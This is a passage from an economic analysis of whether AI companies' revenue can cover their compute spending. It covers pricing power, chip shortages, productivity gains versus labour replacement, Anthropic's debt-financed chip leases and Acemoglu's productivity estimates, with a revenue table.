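So far, customers haven't kept buying the same kind of work. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from its newest models. People who pay for the newest model see much less of the price decline because they are buying something better each time. An AI company can therefore keep a good share of the value as long as it stays ahead.

Staying ahead is expensive, and a lead can disappear quickly. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 to a period when its models were less competitive in practice: users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Anthropic still grew, so its customers did not all leave as soon as a rival caught up. But Lorica notes that many large customers can cut their spending without waiting out a long contract.

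A shortage of computing capacity also helps keep prices up. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026) reported that Anthropic's capacity was not keeping up with demand, and that paying customers faced usage limits and outages. A company in that position has little reason to cut prices, because it couldn't serve the new customers that lower prices would attract. If its rivals are also short of chips, they can't easily take its customers.

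A chip shortage helps the industry as a whole earn back its investment, but an AI company that rents most of its chips may not get much of the extra money, because chip owners and manufacturers can also charge more. Anthropic paid a high price for short-term computing in the third quarter. The shortage could also end once the data centres now under construction open.

The fourth premise is the least certain. AI companies currently charge well above the cost of serving their customers, and Anthropic's accounts show that this can support a large business. But a lead of a few months and a shortage of chips are weak grounds for expecting the same margins on trillions of dollars of work over many years.

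### Companies can pay for AI without replacing anyone

Even if all four premises were true, they would not show that AI has to replace workers. A business can pay for AI out of the extra output its staff produce with it. Suppose AI makes knowledge workers 5% more productive. Using Anthropic's figure of $40 trillion, that would be a gain of $2 trillion a year. If AI companies kept a fifth of that, they would earn $400 billion a year without anyone losing paid hours.

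Whether this happens depends on how much more output customers want. Lorica points out that companies tend to build more software when it becomes cheaper to produce. An insurer, however, has only as many claims to process as its customers make, so if its staff process them 5% faster, it will need about 5% fewer hours of work. Programmers were among the first heavy users of AI, so the industry's early revenue may come disproportionately from work that expands when it becomes cheaper.

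Tawil (2026) points out in *The AI Labor Debate* that AI could hollow out jobs, reshape them gradually, create new ones, or do all three at once. AI is clearly replacing some human work. In a survey by Epoch AI and Ipsos, one in five American workers said AI now does work they used to hand to a coworker or contractor (Epoch AI, *Economic impact of AI*). That finding does not show how many fewer hours employers pay for.

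The wage pool may also change in size. Erdil and Barnett expect widespread automation to make the economy grow much faster, perhaps ten times as fast as today. In that case, AI companies could earn a lot from goods and services that don't exist yet. They would still be automating labour, but today's wages would no longer limit their revenue.

### Investors could lose money instead

The first premise is about what investors need, but they don't always get it. During the dot-com boom, companies spent an estimated $500 billion on internet infrastructure, according to Blake, and ended up with too much. The technology later became enormously valuable, but many of the original investors didn't benefit. If AI revenue falls short, new owners could buy data centres for a third of what they cost to build, and would then need only about a third as much revenue to earn the same return.

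How Anthropic finances its computing shows who might bear such a loss. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion, Anthropic announced a building programme. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces almost $50 billion of debt behind that programme. About $34.5 billion of the debt goes to a separate company, which buys Google-designed AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the lenders.

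If Anthropic stops paying, the chipmaker Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the equipment. It then covers remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. Lenders of the other $4.5 billion have no such protection and are repaid last. They receive 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. Google provides similar support for another $15.2 billion of data centre loans.

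An interest rate of 8.5% suggests that even the unprotected lenders think a default is possible but unlikely. Cheaper borrowing also reduces the revenue the equipment has to earn. Lowering the rate from 10% to 5.75% would reduce the annual revenue required for the industry's $1 trillion a year from about $1.3 trillion to about $1.2 trillion, so interest rates matter much less than the amount of equipment.

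Companies can still reduce that amount. Anthropic can cancel about $189 billion of the contracts Tully counts. Lenders for the Google chips release their money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives. The industry could also sign fewer new contracts. No company wants to cut back alone, because a firm with too little capacity risks losing its customers to a rival. But if lenders became more cautious, all the companies might have to slow down at once, and they would then need less revenue.

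### Would automation save enough?

The economist Daron Acemoglu offered a much more modest view of AI in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated the effect on productivity in this way:

productivity gain = share of tasks that firms automate × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu assumed that about 20% of tasks, weighted by pay, are exposed to AI. He also assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of these within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. On those tasks they would save 27% of labour costs, which is about 14% of total costs. Multiplying 4.6% by 14% gives a productivity gain of roughly 0.66% over the decade. He lowered this to 0.53% because early experiments had tested AI on relatively easy tasks.

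Under these assumptions, AI companies would fall far short of the money they need. The first row of the table applies the assumptions to the world's $60 trillion in wages, which is generous because Acemoglu was writing about the US. The other rows use higher, illustrative figures.

| Open tasks that firms automate | Labour cost saved on them | Wages saved per year | AI revenue at a 25% share |
|---|---|---|---|
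| 23% | 27% | $0.75 trillion | $190 billion |
| 50% | 27% | $1.6 trillion | $405 billion |
| 50% | 50% | $3 trillion | $750 billion |

Some of Acemoglu's inputs are now out of date. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, in which a firm often had to pay for its own specialised system. A firm can now use a general model with far less preparation, and the price of a given ability has fallen many times over since 2024, so automation should be profitable for many more tasks. The 27% came from early experiments in which people used a chatbot to help them write documents or answer customers. Agents can now complete some long tasks with little help, which could save much more. His warning about easy tasks is still relevant, because success is easier to test in coding than in many other jobs.

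Revenue has also grown faster than Acemoglu's estimate suggests. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together earned the equivalent of $108 billion a year, already more than half of the $190 billion in the first row, which his assumptions would produce only after ten years. Some of the $108 billion comes from consumers, and some from firms that are still experimenting or are paying for additional output, so the total doesn't measure wages saved. But it does make the first row look too pessimistic.

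The third row would meet J.P. Morgan's $650 billion, but not the $1.3 trillion a year that current spending seems to require. To reach $1.3 trillion from saved wages alone, AI companies would have to keep more than 40% of the savings in the third row, or automate much more work than is assumed there.
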